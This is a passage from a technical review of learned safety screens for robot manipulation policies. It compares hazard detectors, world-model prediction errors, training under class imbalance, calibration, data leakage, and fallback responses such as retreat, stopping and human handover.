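Shan and colleagues trained several detectors on WAtcher's hazard data, using labels from recorded events, and compared their balanced accuracy on three test sets. The blind set has 1,352 new windows, 613 of them hazardous. The last column covers four tasks that are not in the training data.

| Detector | 300 questions | Blind set | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
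| Small network reading robot state and commands | 78.7% | 74.4% | 60.6% |
| SAFE-style probe | 83.5% | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 89.6% | 87.9% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 89.4% | 73.7% |
| Safe-Guard | 94.2% | 92.1% | 75.9% |

On the blind set, the selected version of Safe-Guard caught 92.5% of hazards and raised false alarms on 8.1% of safe chunks. A conventional collision check, which calculates the arm's position from its joint angles, raised fewer false alarms (3.9%) but caught only 48.3% of hazards, even though it used the exact shapes and positions of objects, which a real robot would rarely have. It can predict that the arm will hit a glass but not that a cup will slide out of the gripper.

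The ContactGuard-style monitor is a competing team's reimplementation, and it has to detect drops and collisions that the original was not designed to detect. The comparison still seems reasonably fair, because this monitor, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and Safe-Guard were each tuned over 24 configurations. Safe-Guard's small size is more impressive than its accuracy, since it leads the Qwen model by 2.7 points while being thousands of times smaller.

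The gap to general multimodal models is much larger. Of the ten tested on the 300 questions, GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest at 73.0%, while GPT-6-Astra scored 72.5%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%. Safe-Guard caught 22 of the 26 hazards that at least eight of the ten models missed.

These models had a harder task because they received only the camera views, the robot's state and the commands, with an explanation of the units and timing. They had no imagined frames, hazard rules or examples. Most of the collisions they missed involved commands that gave target joint angles for two arms. To predict these collisions, a model has to calculate where each part of both arms will end up. With richer inputs and one example of each hazard type, the best of them reached 81.0%.

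The Qwen model fine-tuned on the hazard data came within about three points of Safe-Guard. Its inputs included WAtcher's imagined frames and a drawing of the gripper's planned path. The gap between Safe-Guard and the general models therefore probably comes mostly from hazard training and how the motion was presented, and less from Safe-Guard's architecture.

### How much the imagined future adds

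Shan and colleagues retrained Safe-Guard with different images of the future to measure the value of prediction, and compared the versions on a validation set. Predicting the candidate's own outcome raised balanced accuracy by 4.8 points over using the current views alone. Using the nominal future, which the video expert predicts for the policy's own actions, raised it by only 1.1 points.

The difference arises because most candidates in the data are altered versions of an expert's chunk. If the alteration opens the gripper, the nominal future still shows the cup travelling safely across the table, because it shows how the task normally continues. Screening requires a prediction of what the altered chunk would do.

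Adding the candidate's imagined future produced a gain of 7.9 points for lost support, which includes slips and drops, and 2.6 points for unintended contact. This difference would be expected if the commanded position already implies most collisions, while a slip appears only in the outcome. The commands are still Safe-Guard's most important input. Replacing the imagined frames with those from another window lowered its balanced accuracy by 10.9 points, while replacing the commands lowered it by 36.8 points.

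Using the policy's own video expert also worked better than training a separate world model of the same design (89.7% against 87.6%). However, the video expert may share the policy's errors, which average accuracy does not reveal. If a reflection makes the policy misjudge where a cup is, the video expert may misjudge it too and predict a successful grasp. A separate world model could make the same mistake but would be less likely to. An ordinary VLA policy has no video expert, so screening its chunks this way would require a separate world model.

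### PAV: predicting what the policy will see

The policy-aligned predictive verifier (PAV), the prefix-scoring verifier of Kim and colleagues, predicts how the policy's internal description of the scene will change as the robot executes the chunk. This description combines the images with the instruction, so it should keep the details that matter for the task. For instance, when the robot has to put the cup on the left plate, the plate's position matters more than the pattern on the wall.

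For π0.5 with chunks of 50 commands, PAV compresses 6,176 numbers from the policy into 128 and divides the chunk into ten blocks of five commands. A small recurrent network predicts the 128 numbers after the first block, uses that prediction to compute the next one, and continues to the end of the chunk. The verifier reads only these predictions when it gives each block its validity *q*. The score for the first *k* blocks is

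*S*<sub>*k*</sub> = (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>*k*</sub>)<sup>1/√*k*</sup>.

If every block has a validity of 0.95, the first five scores under the square-root rule are 0.950, 0.930, 0.915, 0.903 and 0.892. The fifth is below PAV's threshold of 0.90, so the robot executes four blocks, or 20 commands. A plain product would fall to 0.857 at the third block, and the robot would stop after 10 commands. With the threshold fixed at 0.90, average success on LIBERO was 94.65% with the square-root rule and 88.6% with the plain product.

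A predictor can learn to ignore the commands, because a robot in a familiar task usually does much the same thing next. To prevent this, training also gives the network a substitute chunk from another moment in the same task. The training loss includes a penalty unless the network predicts the observed future better from the executed chunk than from the substitute, by a set margin. On new episodes, the similarity between predicted and observed descriptions was 0.94 for executed chunks and 0.53 for substitutes, where 1 is a perfect match.

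Kim and colleagues then removed the prediction step and scored each prefix directly from the current scene and the commands. The success rate fell from 94.65% to 84.55%, and the policy had to generate 22.3 chunks per episode instead of 14.0. Predicting DINOv2 features instead of the policy's own features gave a success rate of 87.0%.

These gaps may overstate the value of prediction, because the shared threshold of 0.90 may have suited the full version better than the others. The attention-based method from *VLA Knows Its Limits*, which does not predict the future, also reached 94.45% in the same setting with 12.7 chunks per episode.

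The results on a real Franka arm are stronger. Over three tasks with 30 trials each, PAV averaged 74.4% success, compared with 41.1% for the best fixed execution horizon. Kim and colleagues did not run the attention-based method on the arm.

PAV learns from task outcomes, so it would let the robot knock over a glass if the task still succeeded. But its method of scoring successive predictions could suit a safety screen. If trained on labels from recorded events, the same network could let the robot approach the cup but stop it before the command that loosens its grip. ContactGuard cannot do this because it uses only the last prediction.

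### When the world model imagines the wrong outcome

A world model used for screening must predict accidents accurately, but its training recordings contain few of them. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give the example of a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The training data never showed the car entering one of these areas. When commands drove the car into that area, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a screen relying on this prediction would have approved commands that led to a crash.

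Checking whether the predicted scene looks unusual does not help here, because the imagined scene was perfectly ordinary. The unfamiliar part was the step that led to it. Seo and colleagues therefore judge each combination of a scene and a command. They train several predictors on the same data and calculate

*u* = *H*(all predictions pooled) − average of *H*(each prediction),

where *H* is entropy. The second term removes the randomness that every predictor expects, such as the way a towel crumples. What remains is large when the predictors disagree with one another, which tends to happen when the data has not taught them the answer. If *u* exceeds a threshold, the system counts the step as a failure, however safe the imagined scene looks.

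They built this rule into a latent safety filter, a relative of the screens above that looks further ahead. Its value function is

*V*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>) = min( *l*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*z*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) ),

where *l* is negative if the latent *z*<sub>*t*</sub> shows a failure, and the maximum runs over all possible next actions *a*. Training adds a discount factor, which the formula leaves out. A negative *V* means that the robot will fail even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The filter predicts the result of the policy's next action and substitutes the safest action if the value is too low. Because it learns *V* inside the world model, a wrong prediction can mislead it both during training and at run time.

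Like disagreement between a policy's samples, disagreement between predictors does not detect an error that they all share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Every predictor had learned the old speed, so disagreement stayed low throughout the zone even though they were all wrong. A filter based on disagreement let the car collide.

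Their remedy compares each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. The size of recent errors sets a radius *q*, and the filter uses the worst value within that distance of the new prediction *ẑ*:

*V*<sub>cautious</sub> = min *V*(*z*) over all *z* with ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖ ≤ *q*.

As a simplified example, suppose the world model predicts that the gripper will pass 5 centimetres from a glass, and the filter requires at least 2 centimetres of clearance. If recent predictions were off by 1 centimetre, the worst-case clearance is 4 centimetres and the chunk passes. If they were off by 4 centimetres, the worst-case clearance is 1 centimetre and the filter rejects the chunk. The prediction errors grew as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time.

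Comparing predictions with later observations helps only if it exposes the error before the robot does something dangerous. A robot may not be able to tell that a cup is unusually slippery until the cup first moves in the gripper. Screening whole chunks makes this problem worse because the robot may execute many commands between comparisons. ContactGuard makes only one prediction per grasp. An engineer could run ContactGuard's world model throughout the approach and compare each prediction with the frames that follow. This would reveal a badly calibrated camera or a change in the arm's speed, but probably not a slippery surface. As published, ContactGuard and Safe-Guard both use their predictions without estimating how reliable they are.

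Errors can also make a screen too strict. If the world model gives nearly the same latent to a firm grip and a loose one, no scorer can tell them apart, and a cautious system has to reject both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this by grouping recorded steps with similar latents and actions and checking how far safe and unsafe labels overlap in each group. It compares a classifier added to a finished world model, a world model trained with safety labels from the start, and a separate encoder trained for safety. The separate encoder had the least overlap and rejected the fewest safe actions. ContactGuard's probe resembles the first design because it reads latents that weren't trained for safety, which may account for some of the good grasps it rejected.

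A better world model would probably not be enough to make Safe-Guard reliable on new tasks. Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy was 16 points lower on the unseen tasks than on the blind set. The accuracy of the small network that read only the robot's state and commands fell by 14 points, even though it did not use a world model. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the scorer's training data, which covered too few tasks.

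## Training when unsafe chunks are rare

Sun and colleagues labelled 1,284,485 chunks for Pre-VLA, of which about 5%, or roughly 64,000, were invalid. A screen that accepted every chunk would be right about 95% of the time on this data but would never stop a bad one. Ordinary training also pushes a network towards accepting chunks, because cross-entropy, the usual loss, adds up the errors over all chunks. Most of those chunks are valid, so a rare kind of hazard has little influence on the network.

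Accuracy can even rank screens in the wrong order. The simplest version of Pre-VLA caught 92% of the invalid chunks in its test set but had an accuracy of only 70%. Accepting everything would have scored about 89%. (The paper describes this test set as 20% invalid, but its precision and error rates fit together only if the share is about 11%.)

Engineers can give invalid chunks more weight, show them to the network more often, concentrate training on the chunks it gets wrong, or deliberately create more hazards. All four methods help, but they also make the score harder to interpret.

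### Class weights

The simplest remedy multiplies each chunk's loss by a weight that depends on its class. A common choice is

*w*<sub>*c*</sub> = *N* / (2*N*<sub>*c*</sub>),

where *N* is the number of chunks and *N*<sub>*c*</sub> the number in class *c*. With 1,000 chunks, 50 of them invalid, an invalid chunk gets a weight of 10 and a valid one a weight of 0.53. Each class then has a total weight of 500.

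Zheng and colleagues use this formula to train ContactGuard's probe, where it probably makes little difference. In their live test, 22 of 50 box grasps failed, and the same proportions in training would give failures a weight of 1.14 and successes a weight of 0.89. If only 5% of chunks were invalid, as in Pre-VLA, an invalid chunk would count 19 times as much as a valid one.

Large weights also magnify labelling errors. If the labelling rule wrongly marks 1% of the 950 valid chunks as invalid, the invalid class grows to about 60 chunks, 16% of them mislabelled. Each mislabelled chunk then counts about 16 times as much as a correctly labelled valid chunk. Pre-VLA's critic-based labels can contain such errors near the cut-off.

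Weighting the chunks doesn't change which ones the network is trained on. If 5% of chunks are invalid, about one in five random batches of 32 contains no invalid chunks. The next batch may contain two or three with large weights, so the network's updates become erratic.

### Batches with a fixed share of failures

Pre-VLA avoids this by filling 30% of every training batch with invalid chunks. Each GPU processes 512 chunks at a time, so about 154 are invalid, compared with 26 under random sampling. Training therefore uses each invalid chunk six times as often, or about 60 times over the ten passes if each pass draws as many chunks as the training set contains.

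Extra copies of unsafe chunks add no new hazards, and a network trained on the same image 60 times may start to memorize it. The problem is worse when the failures come from only a few episodes.

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, trained a small network to predict task failure from the internal features of a VLA policy. Their three policies failed in 4.8% to 17.3% of recorded episodes, and the failures were spread unevenly across the LIBERO task suites. For π0-FAST, 56% of frames from failed episodes came from LIBERO-Long and only 7% from LIBERO-Object. To keep the network from specialising in the hardest tasks, they sampled equally from eight groups, one for the successes and one for the failures in each of four suites.

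This includes every suite, but some groups are probably very small. In later tests, π0.5 failed only about 0.8% of LIBERO-Object episodes. If its 14,000 recorded episodes were divided evenly among the suites and those from LIBERO-Object failed at the same rate, 28 failed episodes supplied an eighth of the 100,000 sampled frames. Each would have contributed about 450 frames, many of them almost identical.

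*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets more training examples from each accident. Its risk predictor learns from windows sampled at regular intervals and more densely just before a hazard. It predicts whether a hazard will occur within a fixed number of steps and how soon. One dropped cup therefore provides many positive examples of the grip getting worse. Because these windows all show the same drop, 20 of them are far less informative than 20 separate drops.

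### Focal loss

Most valid chunks are easy: the arm moves through empty space and nothing is nearby. Focal loss reduces the influence of chunks that the network already judges correctly. If *p* is the safety confidence, Pre-VLA's version is

loss for a valid chunk = −*α*(1 − *p*)<sup>*β*</sup> log *p*,

loss for an invalid chunk = −(1 − *α*) *p*<sup>*β*</sup> log(1 − *p*),

with *α* = 0.25 and *β* = 2. The logarithms alone would give ordinary cross-entropy.

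| Chunk | Safety confidence | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and easy | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.00003 |
| Invalid, but rated fairly safe | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | | 18 | 7,700 |

Under cross-entropy, 18 easy valid chunks together add as much loss as the one dangerous chunk. Under focal loss, it takes about 7,700. The factor *α* increases this number 3-fold because it weights invalid chunks at 0.75 and valid ones at 0.25. The squared terms increase it another 144-fold, since 0.60 is 12 times 0.05.

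A mislabelled chunk gets a high focal loss, just as a difficult one does. Suppose the network correctly gives a harmless chunk a confidence of 0.95, but the critic has labelled it invalid. Its focal loss is about 2.0, eight times that of the dangerous chunk in the table. Focal loss therefore gives the most weight to label errors, which is tolerable only if there are few of them.

### Pre-VLA's joint loss

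Sun and colleagues combine three terms:

*L* = *L*<sub>focal</sub> + 0.2 *L*<sub>soft</sub> + 0.05 *L*<sub>reg</sub>.

The soft-threshold term replaces the labels 1 and 0 with a gradual target *s*, which depends on the chunk's standardised advantage *Ã*:

*L*<sub>soft</sub> = −*s* log *p* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*),

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*Ã* + 0.21)/0.25)).

A chunk with *Ã* = −0.12 counts as valid and one with *Ã* = −0.31 as invalid, although the critic barely distinguishes them. Their soft targets are 0.59 and 0.40, so the term doesn't force the network to separate them sharply. A collision with *Ã* = −2.40 has a target of almost exactly 0.

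The soft term has a large effect on ordinary chunks. A chunk with an average advantage (*Ã* = 0) has a target of 0.70, so at a confidence of 0.95 its weighted soft-threshold loss is 0.19, thousands of times its focal loss. The two terms balance at a confidence of about 0.75, even if the network is certain that the chunk is valid. The soft term therefore restores much of the loss that focal weighting removes from easy chunks.

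The regression term trains the second head, whose output *Â* predicts the advantage:

*L*<sub>reg</sub> = ½(*Â* − *Ã*)<sup>2</sup>.

Sun and colleagues say that the regression term regularises *z*, the representation that both heads take as input. That seems unlikely, because *z* comes from a frozen backbone and an averaging step with no trainable parameters, so training can't change it. Unless the two heads share layers, the term improves only the advantage score, which Pre-VLA uses as a fallback.

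The tests don't show how much each term contributes. Compared with the simplest version, a version with the imbalance-aware loss lowered the false pass rate from 8.4% to 5.0% and the false reject rate from 32.7% to 23.1%. The full system, which adds a calibrated probability threshold, lowered them to 2.0% and 4.9%. Moving the threshold on a fixed score can't lower both rates, and both fell a lot, so something besides the threshold probably changed too.

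### Converting the score back to a probability

A network trained on batches with 30% invalid chunks learns what is likely in those batches. On the robot, where perhaps 5% of chunks are invalid, its risk estimates are too high. If only the proportions differ, the correction is a multiplication of the odds:

odds on the robot = odds in training × [*π*<sub>robot</sub>/(1 − *π*<sub>robot</sub>)] / [*π*<sub>batch</sub>/(1 − *π*<sub>batch</sub>)],

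where *π* is the share of invalid chunks.

Pre-VLA rejects chunks with a safety confidence below 0.275. If the score were calibrated on the training batches, a chunk at that threshold would have a 72.5% chance of being invalid, or odds of 2.64. Multiplying by the correction factor, 0.0526/0.4286 = 0.123, lowers the odds to 0.32 and the probability to about 24%. A class weight of 3 to 1, like the one in Pre-VLA's focal loss, inflates the odds by another factor of 3, and correcting for that too lowers the probability to about 10%.

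This simple correction fails for focal loss, which also moves scores towards the middle. If a network minimised the focal term alone and did so perfectly, a score of 72.5% would mean a probability of 82% in the training batches and 36% on the robot, far from the 10% above. Engineers could still calculate the probability from that network's score, but Pre-VLA's soft-threshold term rules out an exact correction. Its effect on the score depends on the chunk's advantage, and two chunks with the same score can have different advantages. Engineers therefore need to calibrate the score on separate chunks recorded in their natural proportions.

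A screen that only ranks chunks from one scene can ignore this distortion, because multiplying all the odds by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. The distortion does matter when a fixed threshold is used across several tasks. SmolVLA, the smallest policy tested by Landeg and Tambe, failed 39% of episodes on LIBERO-Long and about 5% on LIBERO-Object. Their system intervenes when its failure score passes 0.97. If the scores were calibrated on equal numbers of successes and failures in each suite, 0.97 would correspond to a 95% chance of failure on LIBERO-Long but only 64% on LIBERO-Object. (This ignores the extra frames in longer, failed episodes.) The thresholds they chose for the three policies, from 0.90 to 0.99, also suggest that the scores are inflated.

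The base rate also affects how often a rejection is correct. On Pre-VLA's test set, 72% of the rejected chunks were invalid. If 5% of chunks were invalid and the error rates stayed the same, the screen would reject 49 of the 50 invalid chunks in every 1,000 but also 47 of the 950 valid ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be mistakes.

### Keeping near-duplicates out of the test set

Camera frames taken a quarter of a second apart are often nearly identical. If engineers split chunks at random into training and test data, most test chunks will have a near-duplicate in the training set. With a 92 to 8 split, as in Pre-VLA, the chance that at least one of a chunk's two neighbours is in the training set is over 99%. A screen could then score well on the test data by memorizing how each episode went. Repeating the rare failures dozens of times in training makes this data leakage worse,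 because the network memorizes those frames best.

Sun and colleagues do not say whether they kept whole episodes together, so their false pass rate of 2% may be too optimistic. Their results on new episodes are weak evidence that it is. At the error rates in their test, the screen should reject about 10% of chunks when 5% are invalid. It rejected 16% in 60 newly recorded successful episodes, although successful episodes should contain fewer invalid chunks than average. The difference could also come from the policy, because the training data came from reinforcement-learning runs, which the new episodes did not necessarily resemble.

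Splitting by episode is not always enough. The candidates that WAtcher's pipeline creates from one saved scene all begin with the same images. If some went into training and others into the test, the screen could recognise the scene. Shan and colleagues therefore kept every scene, random seed and source group in their 300-question benchmark out of both training and validation. Zheng and colleagues collected their live test grasps separately and kept them out of the unlabelled data for the world model. They computed the averages for standardising the inputs from the training data alone. Including test data in those averages would be another leak that is easy to miss.

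Tuning can also leak information. Landeg and Tambe chose their settings on three random seeds, then reported results over those three and two new ones. For π0.5 on LIBERO-Long, success rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all five seeds. The average gain was 0.7 points on the two new seeds, which implies about 2.2 on the other three. For the other two policies, the gains were nearly the same on new and old seeds.

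Keeping training and test data strictly separate is hard with very few failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained its real-robot monitor on at most 11 failures of one task and 14 of another. It left out one complete attempt at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. This keeps related frames together and uses all the data, but it can't make up for having so few attempts. The detection score was 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The operator also stopped failing attempts early, so only 9% to 14% of their frames, about two seconds' worth, came after the failure began.

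### Deliberately produced hazards

Staging accidents, as WAtcher's pipeline does, provides new failures instead of copies of existing ones. The odds correction does not apply to such data, because staged hazards may look different from those a policy causes on its own.

A screen can exploit that difference. Suppose a pipeline alters half of its chunks, and 60% of the altered ones cause an accident, compared with 1% of the others. A screen that detected only the alteration would catch 98% of the hazards and raise false alarms on 29% of the safe chunks. Its balanced accuracy would be 85%, even though it had not been trained to distinguish safe from unsafe chunks among the altered ones or among the unaltered ones.

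Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, argues that a detector trained on failures made by editing labels learns the editing rule. He instead produced failures through simulated physics, by shifting objects slightly and varying their friction while a scripted controller ran, but the data still contained a simulation artifact. In a task where one arm hands a cube to the other, a detector using only joint velocities caught 97% of the failures that the robot had logged as successes. In the first part of the movement, the average velocity feature was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This difference was about one standard deviation because the simulator had no sensor noise, and Bedi expects a real robot's noise to hide it. The study covers only two tasks and one random seed, but any screen trained on clean simulated joint readings could rely on similar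 differences.

Labelling by outcome, as in WAtcher's data, helps somewhat. *VPTwin* (2026), a paper on video prediction for robot planning, does the same for 118 failure episodes made by altering successful ones. A grasp counts as successful only if the object rises at least 5 centimetres, returns to the table upright and stays still over the last eight frames. However, correctly labelled episodes may still show signs of the alteration. In the grasping episodes, each alteration begins five frames before the gripper first opens and tends to reverse the arm's direction, so a network could learn to detect sudden reversals at that moment instead of failed grasps.

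More realistic alterations leave fewer such clues. *Guardian* (2025) bases its failure types partly on an analysis of actual mistakes by robot policies. Dream2Fix, the system in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026), changes successful demonstrations at key moments, for example by closing the gripper late or too weakly. It then discards synthetic failures that look wrong, don't fit the learned relation between actions and motion, or require unsafe arm movements.

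The most direct test uses a policy's own unaltered chunks. Shan and colleagues replayed every chunk their policy proposed during closed-loop trials. Safe-Guard had rejected 82.0% of the hazardous chunks and 5.3% of the safe ones. Its balanced accuracy was about four points lower than on the blind set, which came from the hazard pipeline. A screen that relied mainly on signs of tampering would have done much worse on these chunks.

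### Hazards missing from the training data

None of these remedies adds kinds of accident that are missing from the data. To test how well a screen handles a missing kind, engineers can remove all examples of one kind, such as drops, from the training data and then test on them. Shan and colleagues include a test on held-out families of hazard in an appendix. Safe-Guard's lower accuracy on unseen tasks is a less direct measure, because a new task can involve both unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar accidents.

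*HazardArena* (2026) uses matched pairs of scenes, one safe and one dangerous, to test whether a system understands a hazard. It also trained VLA policies to refuse dangerous tasks, but the policies tended to react to surface patterns. A screen trained on a few staged examples could easily do the same. A general vision-language model placed in front of the robot needs no hazard data, but that safety layer inherited the model's blind spots.

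Lou and colleagues conclude that the amount of data a risk predictor needs grows mainly with the variety of hazards, and that each new type of hazard requires its own representative labels. A screen trained on a thousand collisions and no spills would probably improve more from a few examples of spills than from another thousand collisions.

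## Responding to a low score

After rejecting a chunk, the system must decide what the robot does instead. It can draw another chunk from the policy, execute only the start of the rejected one, correct its commands, retreat, stop or call a person. Each response is safe only under certain conditions.

| Response | When it is safe |
|---|---|
| Draw another chunk | The robot can wait where it is, and the policy is able to produce a good chunk in this scene |
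| Execute only the start | The danger lies in the later commands, and the arm can pause where the shortened chunk ends |
| Correct the commands | The system knows where the obstacles are, and the task tolerates the change |
| Retreat | The path behind the arm is still clear, and the gripper is not holding anything fixed |
| Stop | The arm can hold its position indefinitely, and nothing is moving towards it |
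| Call a person | The person can take over before the damage happens |

### Stopping can cause an accident

Stopping is not always the safest response to a low score, because it halts only the robot. If a cup is slipping through the gripper, holding the fingers still lets it slip further, whereas tightening the grip or lowering the cup to the table might save it. If the robot stops while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing. An arm that stops while pressing on something may keep pressing, and one that stops in the path of a moving trolley gets hit.

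Sudden braking can also make the robot drop the cup. If the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s and stops within 0.05 seconds, the deceleration is 10 m/s², about as strong as gravity. The cup would probably slip from a grip that is only just strong enough to hold it.

Drawing another chunk also makes the robot stop briefly, unless it still has approved commands to execute. In a simulator such as LIBERO, the scene normally freezes while the policy computes, so success there does not show that a real robot could pause safely while a cup is slipping.

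### Pre-VLA's five attempts

The scheduler that Sun and colleagues built for Pre-VLA does not screen chunks during a 20-step warm-up. After that, if a chunk's safety confidence is below 0.275, the policy draws another from the same observation with new random noise. If five chunks in a row fail, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted advantage.

The warm-up exempts the first four chunks, about a fifth of an average LIBERO-Spatial episode, from screening. This saves computation and avoids blocking necessary preparatory movements. The exemption is reasonable if the arm always starts in empty space, but not if the gripper starts beside a glass. An engineer could base it on distance to the nearest object instead of time.

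Because of the fallback after five rejections, Pre-VLA cannot stop the robot from acting. If every chunk the policy produces would knock over a glass, the robot still knocks it over after a short delay, whether the five confidences were just under the threshold or close to zero. Rejection still lowers the risk when the policy produces both good and bad chunks, because the robot then usually executes a good one.

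Sun and colleagues chose this fallback to keep control continuous and avoid endless resampling, which makes sense if the worst outcome is an unfinished task. When the chunks go into a world model instead of a robot, they use a stricter rule and end the imagined episode if the best of the five still looks highly risky. The physical robot has no such rule, even though it can break things. Replacing the fallback with a retreat or a stop would add the veto but lose the episodes that the fallback would have rescued.

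The average number of attempts limits how often the fallback could have run. On LIBERO-Spatial, the policy drew 2.00 chunks per decision. If every scene had the same rejection rate, that rate would be about 52%, and all five draws would fail in 4% of decisions. If the draws in any one scene either all passed or all failed, the same average would mean that all five failed in 25% of decisions. The true figure lies between the two, so in at least about 4% of decisions, the robot executed a chunk that its own screen had rejected.

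### Why five draws are not five chances

Suppose that 20% of a policy's chunks are bad. If each draw were an independent chance, five bad draws in a row would occur in 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.03%, of decisions. But scenes differ. If 5% of chunks are bad in four scenes out of five and 80% are bad in the remaining one, the average is still 20%, yet all five draws fail in

0.8 × 0.05<sup>5</sup> + 0.2 × 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 6.6%

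of decisions, about 200 times as often. A rejection is also evidence that the scene is a hard one. In this example, the next draw is bad 65% of the time after one rejection and 79% of the time after two.

New noise does not remove the errors that all of a policy's samples share, such as misjudging where the cup is.

As with ranking, each extra draw gives the screen another chance to pass a bad chunk. If every chunk in a scene is bad and the false pass rate is 2%, at least one of five draws will pass up to about 10% of the time. Extra draws also take time, during which the observation gets older. Drawing again is therefore most useful once or twice, after which the system should change the robot's situation or hand the problem to somebody else.

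### WAtcher's bounded retreat

WAtcher moves the arm before it queries the policy again. When the risk reaches the threshold, the robot executes none of the chunk, and a recovery controller takes over. Shan and colleagues describe how this works in simulation. The controller keeps the gripper as it is and moves the arm back towards the point where the last accepted chunk began. It then takes a new observation, and the policy proposes a new chunk from there.

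The retreat lasts at most 16 commands, and no joint target may change by more than 0.02 radians from one command to the next. A joint can therefore turn by at most 0.32 radians, or about 18 degrees. If only the shoulder turned, with the arm extended 80 centimetres, the gripper would move about 26 centimetres.

Retracing the arm's path is sensible because the arm has just passed through that space without an accident. Retracing is no longer safe if a person has reached in behind the arm, or if the gripper is holding a drawer handle, in which case the retreat pulls the drawer open. Keeping the gripper as it is works when the rejected chunk would have loosened a firm grip, but it does not help if a cup has already begun to slip.

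A retreat changes the camera images, so the policy is more likely to produce a different chunk than if it sampled again from the same image. It may still repeat the same mistake from a few centimetres further back. WAtcher therefore triggers a protective stop after three rejections in a row, whereas Pre-VLA executes a rejected chunk after five.

Even perfect detection would not make this response entirely safe. Shan and colleagues ran a version that rejected every hazardous chunk and no others, and 5 of 160 simulated trials still contained a hazard. Some of these accidents may have come from the retreat itself, and others from events that developed too slowly for any single chunk to count as hazardous.

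### Handing control to a person

A person can solve problems that the policy cannot, if the handover comes early enough. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) switches control of a two-armed robot between its policy and a human operator. It compares the camera views and proposed commands with those in successful recordings, and rejects the chunk if the views are too unfamiliar or the commands are too far from what the robot did in similar scenes.

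The system checks five times a second and hands control to the operator after two consecutive rejections. The policy keeps control between the two rejections, so an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels another 2 centimetres after the first. The operator holds a second pair of arms that mirror the robot's movements, so they can begin the correction without first aligning the two pairs.

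Returning control to the policy requires a stricter test than taking it away. Tang and Zhi set each threshold from the scores of held-out successful demonstrations. While the policy is in control, a score counts as bad only if it falls among the worst 5% of those scores. Once the operator has taken over, the policy regains control only after two consecutive proposals score outside the worst 30%. With a single threshold, control could switch back and forth when scores are close to it.

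In ten trials, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 centimetres so that the policy would fail to open its lid, and the system handed over control in all ten. It interrupted none of the ten normal trials, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. More importantly, a handover counted as correct up to three seconds after the failed grasp, which is soon enough to rescue the task but too late to stop the robot from breaking a glass.

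AutoIntervene can also detect when a robot is stuck. While the policy is in control, it compares each chunk only with a short stretch of the recordings, which can move forwards but never backwards. If the robot keeps repeating a failed grasp, the stretch eventually reaches the end of the recording, which counts as a rejection. This led to a handover in all ten trials with repeated failures, compared with three in ten when the stretch stayed in place.

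The operator's corrections also become training data. After two rounds of retraining, average success across seven real tasks rose from 31% to 80%, with about two minutes of operator control per task. If the policy improves this way, it should need help less often.

### Executing only the start of a chunk

When the danger comes late in a chunk, the robot can execute only the earlier commands and then observe the scene again. Two recent methods use the policy's own behaviour to choose how many commands to execute. They were designed to raise task success, so they illustrate how to shorten a chunk but not how well shortening prevents harm.

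*Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) presents a method called A3. It samples eight chunks, groups them by the path the gripper would follow, and takes the most central chunk of the dominant group as a draft. The policy then regenerates each command in two tests. One test holds fixed the commands that the samples agreed on more strongly, and the other holds fixed all earlier commands. The robot executes the draft up to the first command that changes too much in either test.

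On four tasks with a real arm, A3 averaged 84.6% success, against 79.2% for the best of four fixed lengths. The difference is 76 successes against 72 in 90 trials, which chance could easily explain, though the best of four is a demanding baseline. A3 executed 13.5 of 20 commands on average, with longer stretches in free space and shorter ones during grasping and placing, as a safety engineer would want.

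*ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two other signals. One measures how much the rapid fluctuations in a chunk change while the policy is generating it. The other measures how evenly the planned speed continues from the movement the robot has just made. In 1,600 simulated episodes with a fixed length, the policy π0 failed 50% of the time when both signals looked good and 97% when both looked bad. Choosing the length from these signals raised the success rate of π0.5 by 6.8 points across 50 simulated tasks.

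Neither method can reject an entire chunk, because each always executes at least one command. ChunkTrust also rescales each signal across the possible lengths at every decision, so the steadiest length gets the top rating even if the whole chunk is poor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that A3, like other checks based on repeated samples, misses errors that the samples share. When they blanked out 60% of the camera image in simulation, A3 still executed 6.3 of 10 commands on average, and the policy failed in about half of its episodes.

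A screen that scores each command for physical hazards, as Safe-Guard does, would better justify shortening a chunk. The system would still have to check that the arm can safely pause where the shortened chunk ends.

### Correcting the motion

A control barrier filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while keeping the robot away from obstacles. It starts with a function *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, such as the distance to a glass minus a margin of 2 centimetres. At each step, the filter finds the command *u* that minimises

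‖*u* − *u*<sub>policy</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>, subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

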